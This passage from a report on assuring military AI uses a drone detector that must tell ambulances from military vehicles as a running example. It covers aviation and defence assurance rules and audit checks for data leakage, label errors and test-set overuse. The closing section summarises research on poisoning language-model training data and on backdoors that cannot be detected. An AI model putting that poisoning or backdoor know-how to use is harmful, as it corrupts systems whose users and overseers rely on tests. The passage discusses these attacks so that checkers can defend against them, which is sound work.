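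Many developers summarise their records in short documents called cards. A model card typically lists the model's version, intended uses, training data, test results and known limitations. A data card describes where a dataset came from, what it contains, how people labelled it and what it is suitable for. A system card covers the whole product, including the safeguards around the model and the developer's tests for dangerous behaviour. Cards help a checker decide which records to ask for, but developers write them, so reading one is a weak check. For example, the detector's data card could truthfully mention footage from "all four kinds of weather" because of those 14 clips.

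### Why the checker should be independent

Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data hidden from developers, because developers who know the examples tend to find ways around them without fixing the wider problem. For example, if developers see a verification clip in which a camouflage net over an ambulance makes the detector fail, they can add similar clips to the training data and keep training until the model gets that one right. Their score goes up, but the model may still fail when the net is a different colour.

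Keeping the data secret does not help with mistakes that the checker shares. Someone who forgot about snow when writing the data specification will probably forget about it again when checking the data. A person from another team may notice, and someone who has flown drones in Norway almost certainly will. A checker may also want the system to pass. Hawkins and colleagues would base the degree of independence on how critical the model is, with separate teams or even separate organisations where necessary. An armed force is independent of its supplier, but it is not a disinterested checker if it badly wants the detector in service.

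### Learning assurance in aviation

Civil aviation is developing its own scheme, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls learning assurance, for checking how developers build machine-learning models. Learning assurance is planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model meets its requirements and can handle new inputs.

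Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why the usual methods for aircraft software are not enough. Requirements are difficult to trace into a trained model, and measuring how much of the software the tests have exercised is also a problem. Every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage by the usual measure.

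Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, working down one side from requirements to the finished part, then up the other as they check the part against each level of requirement. Learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. In the design V, developers specify the data, train a model and verify it on their own computers. In the implementation V, they turn the model into software for the aircraft and verify it again on the aircraft's hardware. Most of the artefacts are similar to those in AMLAS, but the aviation scheme organises them to satisfy a regulator's objectives rather than to support a safety argument.

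EASA wants developers to document the path from raw data to each version of the model, so that an auditor can trace an odd result back to its cause. But applicants who want to argue that their training process reliably produces safe models have to qualify the tools they used, and EASA prefers them to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the frozen model. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in parts that need either of the two highest levels of assurance.

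The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It submitted test results and descriptions of the network's design, ODD and training data, and the FAA and Collins agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that Collins deliberately chose a function that poses little risk. The case therefore shows that a regulator can work with such evidence, but not how much it would require for a dangerous function.

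A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe (as WG-114) and SAE International in the United States (as G-34), has been working since 2019 and is turning the W into a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At a meeting with American regulators that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. They missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and the accompanying document on use cases expected in June 2027. EASA's own rules are also unfinished. It published its first proposal on AI in November 2025, and by September 2026 it had not yet responded to public comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

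### Airbus tries the scheme on military systems

EASA has no authority over military aircraft, which each European country regulates for itself, but military authorities often adapt civil standards. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, Airbus Defence and Space engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart therefore tried out a draft of ED-324 on two invented military systems. The exercise covered the design V, mainly its requirements and architecture. They report no results from a trained model, so their conclusions are about whether people can follow the process, not whether it produces better systems.

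In one case, a tanker aircraft uses a camera to find the aircraft it is about to refuel. The system must work under clear and cloudy skies. The engineers refine this requirement into four lighting conditions (sunny or cloudy, morning or afternoon), require each to make up a quarter of the pictures in most of the datasets, and specify that software will assign the lighting tags by average brightness. A checker could follow every step, and a brightness rule would give consistent tags, though in the detector's footage it might tag a cloudy scene as sunny because of snow on the ground.

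In the other case, which is similar to the detector, software on a drone finds military vehicles, buildings and weapons in infrared pictures and shows them to an operator. The engineers require snow in 20% of the pictures and every picture to be tagged with its environment. Decoys must appear in 10% of the pictures in most datasets, and in 40% of the pictures used to test robustness.

The engineers' own tables are inconsistent, however. The system is supposed to work in deserts, mountains, cities and forests and on coasts, but the more detailed requirement lists snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities. The data specification gives each of these a fifth of the pictures, which leaves none for the desert. The tables are only illustrations, and a real project might well have caught the omission, but a checker can find this kind of gap by comparing the documents before there is any model to test.

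The safety rating is more worrying. The engineers give the target-recognition system the lowest of aviation's five assurance levels because its operation "does not inherently imply safety effects". This may be true for the drone, but people in an ambulance could be harmed if the software marks it as a military vehicle. None of the published requirements mentions civilian vehicles. De Cacqueray and colleagues recommend following the process anyway, for the sake of the mission. However, an armed force that adopted the civil ratings unchanged would still require the least evidence about the detector's most serious error.

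De Cacqueray and colleagues found that they could apply the process to both systems, but that military conditions weaken the documents it depends on. A customer may be unable to tell the supplier where and how it will use the system, which leaves the ODD incomplete or wrong. Secrecy also limits the real footage available. They suggest involving the customer in training the model and generating synthetic data. Synthetic data can make up for a shortage of footage, but the supplier still has to know which conditions to simulate. The customer could also reserve its secret footage for verification, since the supplier's developers would never have seen it.

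An enemy can make an accurate ODD obsolete by using new decoys or jamming the sensor. De Cacqueray and colleagues propose training models on deceptive examples and updating them often. Each update may need new certification or qualification, and they think the civil process may have to change because military systems could need updates more often than civil aviation systems usually do. Letting a model keep learning in service would avoid the wait for a new version, but the draft standard does not cover this.

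## What do defence authorities require of process and of testing?

Armed forces are deciding on AI systems under their own rules while the aviation committees finish their standard. The British rules require both process evidence and behavioural evidence, and mostly leave the risk owner to weigh one against the other. The US Department of Defense (DoD), now also called the Department of War, has issued separate documents on how to test AI, but its guidance on how to build AI is harder to find.

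### The British directive

All Ministry of Defence staff must apply JSP 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI, at every stage of a system's life. Its examples include software that detects and identifies objects in surveillance imagery, so it covers the drone detector. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

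In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, and "should" marks good practice that projects are to apply as far as possible. This distinction affects what a supplier's claim to comply means.

| Subject | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | plans that include steps for meeting the ministry's ethical principles | version-controlled plans, agreed in good time |
| Requirements | an analysis of the hazards that the AI introduces; a clear statement of the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed | coverage of failures in the data as part of the hazard analysis; a statement of how each requirement will be tested and what performance is acceptable |
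| Design | a justification for every software library used, and a check on its output | recorded reasons for choices such as the training settings |
| Data | separate training, test and verification data; recorded provenance from collection onwards; configuration management | verification data collected separately where possible; evidence that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
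| Tests | a demonstration across the whole ODD, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases; a demonstration of safe behaviour outside it | evidence that the tests were sufficient, such as how much of the ODD they covered |

The ministry recommends, but does not require, much of what would make the evidence convincing. If the detector's developers filmed everything in one summer and divided the footage at random into three parts, they would have the separate datasets that the ministry requires. The footage would also pass the recommended check that each part has the same characteristics as the original dataset, because neither the original nor any of the parts would contain snow.

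The compulsory tests would expose the problem. Developers must demonstrate the detector across its whole ODD, so if the ODD includes snow, the test footage must include it too. They could remove snow from the ODD, but they must also demonstrate that the detector behaves safely outside it, and snow can start to fall during a flight. Either way, they have to test the detector in snow, if only to confirm that it warns the operator or stops marking vehicles.

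One compulsory process requirement applies only to machine learning. When engineers cannot break a requirement down into more detailed ones, they must demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the original requirement's intent. For the detector, that means giving reasons why a model trained this way on this many ambulances in each kind of weather should learn to tell ambulances from army lorries. The ministry does not prescribe a method, though AMLAS provides one.

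The directive's "must" requirements also allow exceptions. The ministry accepts that some AI applications cannot meet every requirement, and lets a project depart from one if it assesses and manages the extra risk. Senior officials describe the directive as in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks are still in development. A team that falls short has to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

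Defence authorities also ask for process evidence after a system is fielded. If analysts use the detector to prepare a report, the report must state that AI helped to produce it. Where the risk is high, information about how the developers built and assured the AI should be available to whoever owns the risk of acting on the report. An officer planning a strike from the detector's marks could then find out about the 14 snow clips, if somebody had recorded them and the officer had time to look.

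### Does the ministry put process first?

The ministry refuses to publish a list of AI systems that comply with its ethical principles. In the cover note to the directive, it explains that compliance "is determined by how" a system does something, not by what the system does.

The cover note addresses whether some kinds of system are unacceptable in themselves. It does not rank process above behaviour, though it can sound as if it does. The ministry thinks it possible but unlikely that some kinds of system are inherently unacceptable. It expects that developers could deliver almost any concept well or badly, depending on choices they make at any point in the system's life, so approving a concept does little to establish that the resulting system will be acceptable.

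"How" also covers more than the development record. The ministry bases its policy on meaningful human control, and two detectors with identical records could differ in how much control they give the operator. One might hold each mark on the screen until the operator has checked it, while the other sends marks straight to an artillery unit. Finding out whether operators really exercise control requires watching them use the system, which is behavioural evidence.

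Elsewhere in the directive, the ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain in human terms why a trained model reached a particular decision. It says that the system's effectiveness and performance are what matter, and therefore calls testing and evaluation critically important. A risk owner who knew how often the detector goes wrong could judge whether to use it, even if nobody could say why it marked one particular van.

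The two passages are compatible, but each is easy to quote out of context. A supplier with immaculate records but few tests could cite the first, and a programme manager with good test scores but poor records could cite the second. The ministry did not intend either passage to settle how much development records should count relative to test results.

### How much evidence is enough?

Projects must define performance targets and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The ministry gives no figures for this, and the choice of figure has a large effect on the cost of testing. For the detector's limit of 1 in 1,000, the formula for error-free tests gives these results:

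| Confidence the risk owner asks for | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1,609 |
| 95% | 2,995 |
| 99% | 4,603 |

The 600 clean encounters give about 45%, which is low. A risk owner could still accept it on the grounds that the operator checks every mark and the development record is excellent, and another could reject the same file, without either breaking a numerical rule.

A single scale for all military AI would have drawbacks too. The directive covers personnel software as well as target recognition, and the ministry considers it neither possible nor appropriate to prescribe how projects should handle the differences between assuring AI and assuring ordinary software. But the ministry could have set a minimum level of confidence for each of its five ethical risk ratings, which already determine how senior the approver must be.

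The ministry accepts that where AI replaces a person or an older system, a project may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. Suppose human analysts watching the same kind of video mistake 1 ambulance in 100 for a military vehicle. The project would need 299 encounters without such a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the detector does better, so the existing test is long enough.

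This argument is attractive because it compares the detector with what would happen without it, but it depends on the analysts' error rate, which armies may never have measured. Measuring it would require giving the analysts the same test as the detector. An error rate per encounter also leaves out scale. A detector running on every drone in the fleet will examine far more vehicles than the analysts ever could, so it can make more mistakes in total even at a lower rate.

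The ministry's one outright prohibition is on adopting AI in applications where "assurance risk" is too high. It uses this term for the risk that comes from the assurance process itself. It attributes this risk to imprecise requirements, requirements that engineers cannot trace into the model, excessive complexity, and behaviour that is unpredictable or changes over time.

If nobody has defined "ambulance" in the requirement about ambulances, the testers may have filmed only white vans with red crosses, while the detector will also meet pickup trucks carrying wounded people under a flag. Even a flawless test would then leave out vehicles the detector has to recognise. Someone reading the requirements document would notice this sooner than someone looking at the test score, so the prohibition gives a risk owner grounds to refuse a detector that has passed its tests. But the ministry does not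 say how much assurance risk is too much, and applying the prohibition depends on unaided judgement, as everything else does.

For components whose risk is major or higher, the ministry also wants the people in charge to record why they chose AI over existing technology. That record could later show whether anyone considered leaving the job to analysts.

### The military aviation regulator

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, gives the clearest comparison of the two kinds of evidence in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). It states that testing AI in all foreseeable operating conditions is infeasible and "no substitute for appropriate development assurance", meaning planned checks on how engineers specify, build and verify a system. It takes the same view of complex conventional software.

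So an applicant cannot substitute tests for a sound process, and nothing in the notice permits the reverse. The regulator's more cautious conclusion is that designers should accept that the AI may behave abnormally and should limit the harm it can do.

It therefore mainly advises applicants to design the system so that the AI does as little safety-critical work as practicable and is surrounded by monitors built by traditional methods. If the detector also steered the drone to follow the objects it marked, ordinary software could keep the drone inside a fixed area regardless of the detector's output. Engineers could assure that boundary rule by familiar methods, so safety would depend less on the detector's test results and training record.

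The regulator recommends that early projects use well-suited training methods, such as learning from large, high-quality labelled datasets, and freeze the model before installing it in an aircraft. It expects significant certification problems for systems that perform safety functions and adapt during use.

The process standards that applicants need are not yet final. The regulator suggests several sources to consider, including AMLAS, EASA's guidance and the draft joint European and American standard. Where applicants cannot show compliance because no suitable standard exists, they rely on general safety principles, supported by trials, testing and analysis, and by monitoring in service for evidence that the system is unsafe. The safety case then depends more on behavioural evidence, even though the regulator says that testing cannot replace development assurance. For certified aircraft,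 the regulator asks applicants to agree an approach with it case by case.

The notice is guidance and creates no new regulations. It covers AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, so it probably excludes a detector that only puts marks on a screen. The regulator says, though, that the notice's principles may be useful more widely. As in Airbus's target-recognition example, rules written to keep aircraft safe barely address the people an aircraft's sensors observe.

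### From the directive to practice

The Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance within the ministry, has since published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* to help teams apply the directive. According to the lawyer Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, the handbook supplies templates for model cards and also recommends data cards and system cards, because a model card alone contains too little information about the system around the model. The system card is meant to be the single authoritative record of system-level risks. The handbook also sets out the recommended activities, the evidence each needs, and who should be told about a problem.

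This would help the detector's developers know which documents to write and when to revise them, since the handbook treats assurance as a cycle that continues after fielding. Whittaker describes no rule for when a complete set of cards accompanies a short test, which is the case that troubles a risk owner. The section on law and ethics was unfinished when he wrote.

The second part of JSP 936 includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, but the toolkit is not currently available to the general public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. A supplier new to defence would have to ask a contact in the ministry for it.

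It is hard to judge from public evidence how far practice has followed these requirements. The best source is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises statements from the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers. Seventeen organisations have nominated such an officer, including the army, the navy, the air force and the atomic weapons establishment. Over half of the ministry's organisations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some have written the directive's requirements into their existing checks. A minority reported that they were not yet using AI.

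The ministry calls its implementation "formative". The main obstacle in every statement was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Turning the policy into usable guidance for particular systems was also unfinished, and organisations asked for more consistent contract terms. The ministry sees a risk of fragmented and duplicated work where an organisation lacks the skills to be an informed customer. A record of the detector's training data is of little use to an organisation where nobody can judge the record's quality.

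The MOD is reporting on itself in an upbeat tone, which makes its admissions more credible than its praise. The report gives no count of systems that meet the directive, or of systems that were stopped because they failed to meet it. The MOD explains that the senior officers make sure the right structures exist and do not develop, test or certify anything, so they are not in a position to vouch for individual systems. An annual statement from one of them is evidence about how processes are supervised. It may be accurate and well supported, and still give the detector's risk owner no reason to think that the detector can recognise an ambulance.

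In June 2026 Cockburn and Farrow released an early outside analysis of the practical difficulties of applying JSP 936, based on a structured reading of its requirements. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that they found eight areas of difficulty, the first being whether evidence and argument are adequate. That fits a directive which requires many kinds of evidence and leaves their sufficiency to judgement. Like the ministry's report, their study does not show what happens when a real project submits its file.

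### American rules

DoD divides its testing into two categories. The first is developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system and can change it. The second covers operational tests, in which ordinary users try the system under realistic conditions, and live-fire tests, which examine what happens when weapons hit their targets.

DoD now has AI-specific documents on both operational and developmental testing. Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024), which took effect in December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It implements an instruction on such tests for all military systems, which took effect the same day (DoD, 2024). For the earlier developmental testing, DoD published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February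 2025 (DoD, 2025) and a second guidebook, on autonomous systems, that September (DoD, 2025).

Despite this emphasis on testing, the DoD office responsible for developmental testing acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components, and that the methods and tools for assessing them are still emerging.

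Developmental tests also measure different things from operational ones. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations, and recommends that testers revise their metrics as they learn. For example, a detector's average precision could improve because it draws more accurate boxes around tanks, without helping an operator who needs to know which vehicle is an ambulance.

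According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, a DoD directive reissued in January 2023 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Showing that a weapon meets this requirement takes both process and test evidence, because reviewers can look for it in the design but also need to see whether an operator under pressure has time to use that judgement.

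The detector's American developers would look for process requirements first in the rules on buying software. DoD's main route for software programmes is the Software Acquisition Pathway, which begins with a planning phase and then moves to rapid cycles of development and delivery. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined how well the pathway serves AI. They invented one AI programme and one conventional software programme, broke each into steps, and followed them through the documents and decisions of the planning phase. At each point they asked whether the official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support.

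The guidance did well on cybersecurity and on dividing software into modules. It gave weak direction, or none, on four matters specific to machine learning:

- how to manage training data;
- how to trace a model back to its origins;
- when to retrain it;
- what to do when its performance drifts.

Lugo and Davis found advice on several of these in supplementary documents, but important gaps remained. They list 20 documents that a programme office may have to consult, and the five that deal specifically with AI are all supplementary. Programme offices have to interpret the guidance themselves, and their interpretations vary. The pathway requires plans that include a test strategy, a cybersecurity strategy and a product support strategy. A programme office drawing up those plans for the detector would have to think about tests from the start, but might never be prompted to check for snow footage.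 It could then discover that the footage was missing only during operational testing, and only if those tests took place in winter.

Neither programme was real, so this finding is only about documents. A well-run office may keep excellent data records without instructions, and a badly run one may ignore the pathway's instructions. The list of 20 documents also omits Manual 5000.101, so it covers the requirements for process better than those for testing. Lugo and Davis propose adding an AI branch to the existing pathway and changing the documents programmes must already produce, which seems more likely to reach a busy programme office than another supplementary guide.

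The claims-based framework from DoD's AI office and its research partners could supply some of what is missing. Kapusta and colleagues would have each project prepare for assurance, establish it and then maintain it. They would also require specific documents, including an assurance plan that sets out how the project will keep its evidence valid throughout the system's life. They argue that this would speed up fielding, because uncertainty about what developers have to show is one reason for the slow adoption of military AI. That is plausible for suppliers who now have to guess what to show. The detector's developers might save less time if they learned from clear requirements that they had to spend a winter filming ambulances. The framework is a proposal in a research paper, and programmes do not have to follow it.

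### Systems from allies

Allies could avoid assessing the same system twice if they accepted a common standard. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, and said the results would inform later versions of the ministry's own directive.

Without such a standard, Britain applies its own policy to AI from abroad. The Responsible AI Senior Officer who receives a foreign system must be satisfied that the system and its data meet British policy, and this duty includes a statement of ethical assurance. If an American programme had built the detector, British testers could repeat the behavioural tests, but they could not go back and record who collected and labelled the training footage. Britain requires that record from the moment of collection, and an American programme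 office that followed only the core guidance might not have known to keep it.

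## What can a process audit find that tests miss?

If British testers reran the American test on the American footage, they would get the same clean score and inherit any fault in how the Americans had produced it. A score can look good even if the test footage overlaps with the training footage, the labels are wrong, the model was repeatedly tuned against the same test, or somebody has planted a hidden response in the model. New footage would expose some of these faults, but filming is expensive. An audit can give testers who already have 600 clean encounters a reason to start again.

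### Training footage in the test

Leakage occurs when a model scores well on a test by using information that it will not have in service. Comparing the files reveals any clip that is in both the training and the test footage, but leakage in video can be less obvious. A drone that films an ambulance beside a barn for four seconds might record 100 frames. If the developers shuffle all their frames and set a fifth aside for testing, about 20 of those frames go into the test footage and 80 into the training footage. A search for identical files finds nothing, yet the detector can pass because it has memorised that scene.

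Alkhatib (2026), in *Data Leakage in Patch-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification*, measured a similar effect in a single overhead picture of Pavia University in Italy. The task was to classify each pixel as one of nine kinds of surface, such as asphalt, trees or bare soil, from the 9-by-9-pixel square around it. When Alkhatib chose the training and test pixels at random, 45% of the area of the test squares also lay inside training squares of the same class. Choosing them from more widely separated parts of the picture cut the overlap to under 2%. Accuracy fell sharply, although the number of training pixels stayed at 94 per class.

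| Model | Accuracy, pixels chosen at random | Accuracy, separated areas |
|---|---|---|
| 3D convolutional network | 96.2% | 55.2% |
| Vision transformer | 91.8% | 51.1% |
| 2D convolutional network | 87.0% | 48.2% |
| MorpMamba (a newer type of network) | 81.1% | 48.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple network) | 69.5% | 50.2% |
| Support vector machine (an older method) | 62.2% | 51.3% |

The four models at the top use surrounding pixels the most, and they lost the most. A buyer comparing the 3D network with the multilayer perceptron would see a lead of 27 points in one column and 5 in the other.

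Leakage does not explain the whole fall in accuracy, because training pixels from a few separate areas are also less varied. *Validating Hyperspectral Image Segmentation* (Nalepa, Myller and Kawulok, 2018) compares two networks. One uses only the light from the pixel itself, so overlapping squares cannot help it. It still lost 6 to 19 points when training and test pixels came from separate areas, partly because some training areas lacked whole classes of surface. The other network, which also uses the surrounding pixels, lost 20 to 37 points, and Nalepa and colleagues attribute the difference to leakage. Of 17 recent papers they inspected, 14 had drawn their pixels at random.

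Leakage affects other fields too. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals come from reviews that looked for errors, so they do not show what share of all models have leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

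In some of the eight types of leakage they describe, a model may rely on a clue it should not have, even though no data is shared. In one of their examples, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. The detector could do something similar if all its ambulance footage came from a medical exercise and the recording software had printed the exercise's name in the corner of every frame.

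Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see how removing leakage changes published results. They found 12 papers that had tested a model on separate data and had released all their code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and only those four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

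According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan had to examine the code and rerun the analysis. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* describes a more direct check on models that rate the quality of images and video. Researchers rebuilt the methods from five publications and got scores far below the published ones. They then added the leaks they suspected to their own versions and reproduced the published scores for four of the five.

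For the detector, the record most likely to reveal leakage is a list of every clip's flight, place, date and vehicle, and the dataset it went into. If one ambulance appears in both training and test footage, the checker can ask for a new split and a new test. The checker also needs the code that prepared the data, since a list with no overlaps would not show that someone had processed the two sets together. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form in which developers must argue that their model has no leakage. It would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers.

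They admit that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that a wrong answer could give false assurance. A list of clips also helps only if it has the right columns. For example, a checker who sorts by flight number will miss that clips from two different flights show the same ambulance. Developers may not know all the ways their clips depend on one another, and they can't record the ones they don't know about.

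### Wrong labels in the test

A test score measures how often a model's outputs match the labels. If the labellers made the same mistake in the training and test footage, the model can learn the mistake, and the test will then count it as correct.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used a program to compare each label with a trained model's predictions and flag the doubtful ones. Five people recruited online then looked at each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was checked. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

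About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. Rates for individual datasets ranged from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (drawings). In ImageNet, the best-known set of photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong, or almost 6%. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the program did not flag.

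Correcting the labels in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, did not change which models scored highest overall. But on the examples that had been mislabelled, larger models did worse than smaller ones because they were better at reproducing the original mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if mislabelled examples became just 6% more prevalent in ImageNet, a small model would outperform a larger one from the same family that beats it on the usual score.

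Wrong labels may do little harm when someone is choosing between models on a carefully made benchmark, but they matter more for the detector, because its permitted error rate of 1 in 1,000 is far below the usual error rate of labels. Suppose the drone met 620 ambulances during the test, and the labellers mistook 20 of them, about 3%, for army lorries. The report would count 600 ambulances. If the detector made the same mistake on 5 of those 20 and no other errors, its true record would be 5 errors in 620 encounters, or 1 in 124, but the report would show none because the detector's 5 wrong answers matched the labels.

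Testers would probably catch the opposite mistake, an army lorry labelled as an ambulance, because the detector's mark on it would look like an error and they would replay the clip to find out what had gone wrong. They have no such reason to replay a clip that counted as a success. Investigating failures therefore tends to remove the label errors that lower the detector's score and leave the ones that raise it.

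A checker should use the labelling log to find the vehicles that labellers disagreed about and recheck those clips, especially where the final label was military. Northcutt and colleagues' method of flagging doubtful labels often reduces the number that people have to check by up to 90%. However, it relies on cases where a model's prediction differs from the label, so it would probably miss a mistake that runs consistently through the data.

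Northcutt and colleagues found labels that were still wrong after all five reviewers had agreed on a correction. When five people label the same blurred roof seen from 2,000 metres, their judgements are not independent, so they can all make the same mistake. A better record would come from outside the video, such as a log of where each vehicle was during an exercise. Footage of real operations has no such log for the enemy's vehicles, which are the ones in doubt.

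### Tuning against the same test

Developers try many versions of a model, and some will test well by luck. Suppose they build forty versions of the detector, and each one wrongly marks 1 ambulance in 200, which is five times the limit. Any one version has a 5% chance of completing the 600 encounters without an error. If the versions' errors were independent, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. The developers could submit that version and truthfully report 0 errors in 600, but it would still wrongly mark 1 ambulance in 200 in service.

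Repeated testing can inflate the score further if the developers use each result to design the next version. In the worst case, according to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), someone who has seen the scores of earlier models can raise the i-th model's test score by an amount on the order of √(i/N), where N is the number of examples in the test, without making the model any better. For the 40th model scored on a 600-example test, √(i/N) is about 0.26. But to gain that much, a developer would have to combine the earlier models deliberately to exploit the test.

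Ordinary tuning seems to do much less harm. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran 1,200 searches, each with 30 versions of a model that differed in settings such as how fast it learned. For each search, they compared the test-set results of the version that did best on the test set and the version that did best on a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10, choosing by the test set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points, depending on the type of model. On a much smaller set of sentence pairs, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points.

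In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches, both methods picked the same version, so looking at the test set gained nothing. The ranking of the different types of model hardly changed on any benchmark. Fregonara and colleagues therefore want researchers to report tuning on the test set openly instead of condemning it.

Evidence from long-used public tests supports the same conclusion. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants can test repeatedly, that found little evidence that scores were substantially inflated. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, discuss new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that two of them had helped to build. Models scored lower on the new tests, but those that had done better on the old tests still did better. Mania and colleagues explain this by the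 similarity between models. If the forty detectors all fail on the same ambulances, the developers effectively get only one chance, and the probability of a lucky pass stays close to 5% instead of rising to 87%.

This offers a risk owner only limited reassurance. Fregonara and colleagues chose their settings at random, and they warn that people who adjust a model after each result could inflate the score more. Their results also concern average accuracy. A gain of 0.1 percentage points is trivial for a classifier that gets 5% of photographs wrong, but the detector is allowed to get only 0.1% of ambulances wrong. The figure can't be applied directly to the detector, but rare errors do leave more room for luck. A detector that errs on 1 ambulance in 200 would be expected to make only three errors in 600 encounters, and with a little luck it could make none.

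The useful record here is an automatic log of every run of any version of the detector on the verification footage. The checker can apply the formula for error-free tests if the log has one entry, but should ask for new footage if it has forty. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of testing, handing the used one over for development.

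A log cannot show how much the score has risen, because that depends on how similar the versions were and what the developers did with the results. It also does not record what developers learn about the test in conversation, such as when a tester mentions over lunch that camouflage nets caused trouble.

The customer can create the same problem on its own. If an army tests detectors from five suppliers on the same 600 encounters, lets each supplier resubmit twice and buys the first detector with a clean record, there may have been fifteen chances for a detector to pass by luck. Each supplier's log would cover at most three of those tests, so the army has to keep its own log of all of them.

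### Poisoned data and planted triggers

All of these faults can arise by accident. An attacker who plants a backdoor has a reason to make the detector perform well on ordinary inputs, because a detector that fails its tests won't be fielded. The backdoor responds only to a trigger the attacker chose, so the 600 encounters would probably not reveal it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that large datasets offer little protection against poisoning, even when an attacker's few examples are mixed with millions of honest ones. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, and gave the largest over forty times as much text as the smallest. The number of malicious documents needed for an attack stayed roughly constant. They saw the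 same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task.

The experiments used language models, so the numbers may be different for a video detector. If the pattern holds, though, spot checks become less useful as the training set grows. Suppose 100 of a million clips are malicious. A checker who opens 300 clips at random has about a 3% chance of seeing one of them. With 100 malicious clips in ten million, the chance is 0.3%, even though the attack might work just as well. The checker might also see a malicious clip and fail to recognise it.

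Provenance records are more promising because they let the checker concentrate on how clips got into the dataset. If 99% of the footage came from the army's own drones and 1% from a public website, the checker can examine that 1% closely or ask the developers to leave it out. Logs of who could add or change files help in the same way. But provenance shows only where a clip came from, and an attacker may have compromised a source that everyone trusts.

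Provenance is also little help if the attacker is the developer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a model can add a backdoor to it that nobody can detect by feeding the model inputs and looking at its outputs. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. Under those assumptions, a tester could not tell the altered model from the original even by increasing the 600 encounters to as many as any real computer could handle.

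For some learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result that the backdoor stays undetectable even to an inspector who has the complete model and all its training data. The dishonest developer can use the prescribed data and training method, and needs to control only the random numbers used in training. An audit of the data would find nothing wrong, because the data would be genuine.

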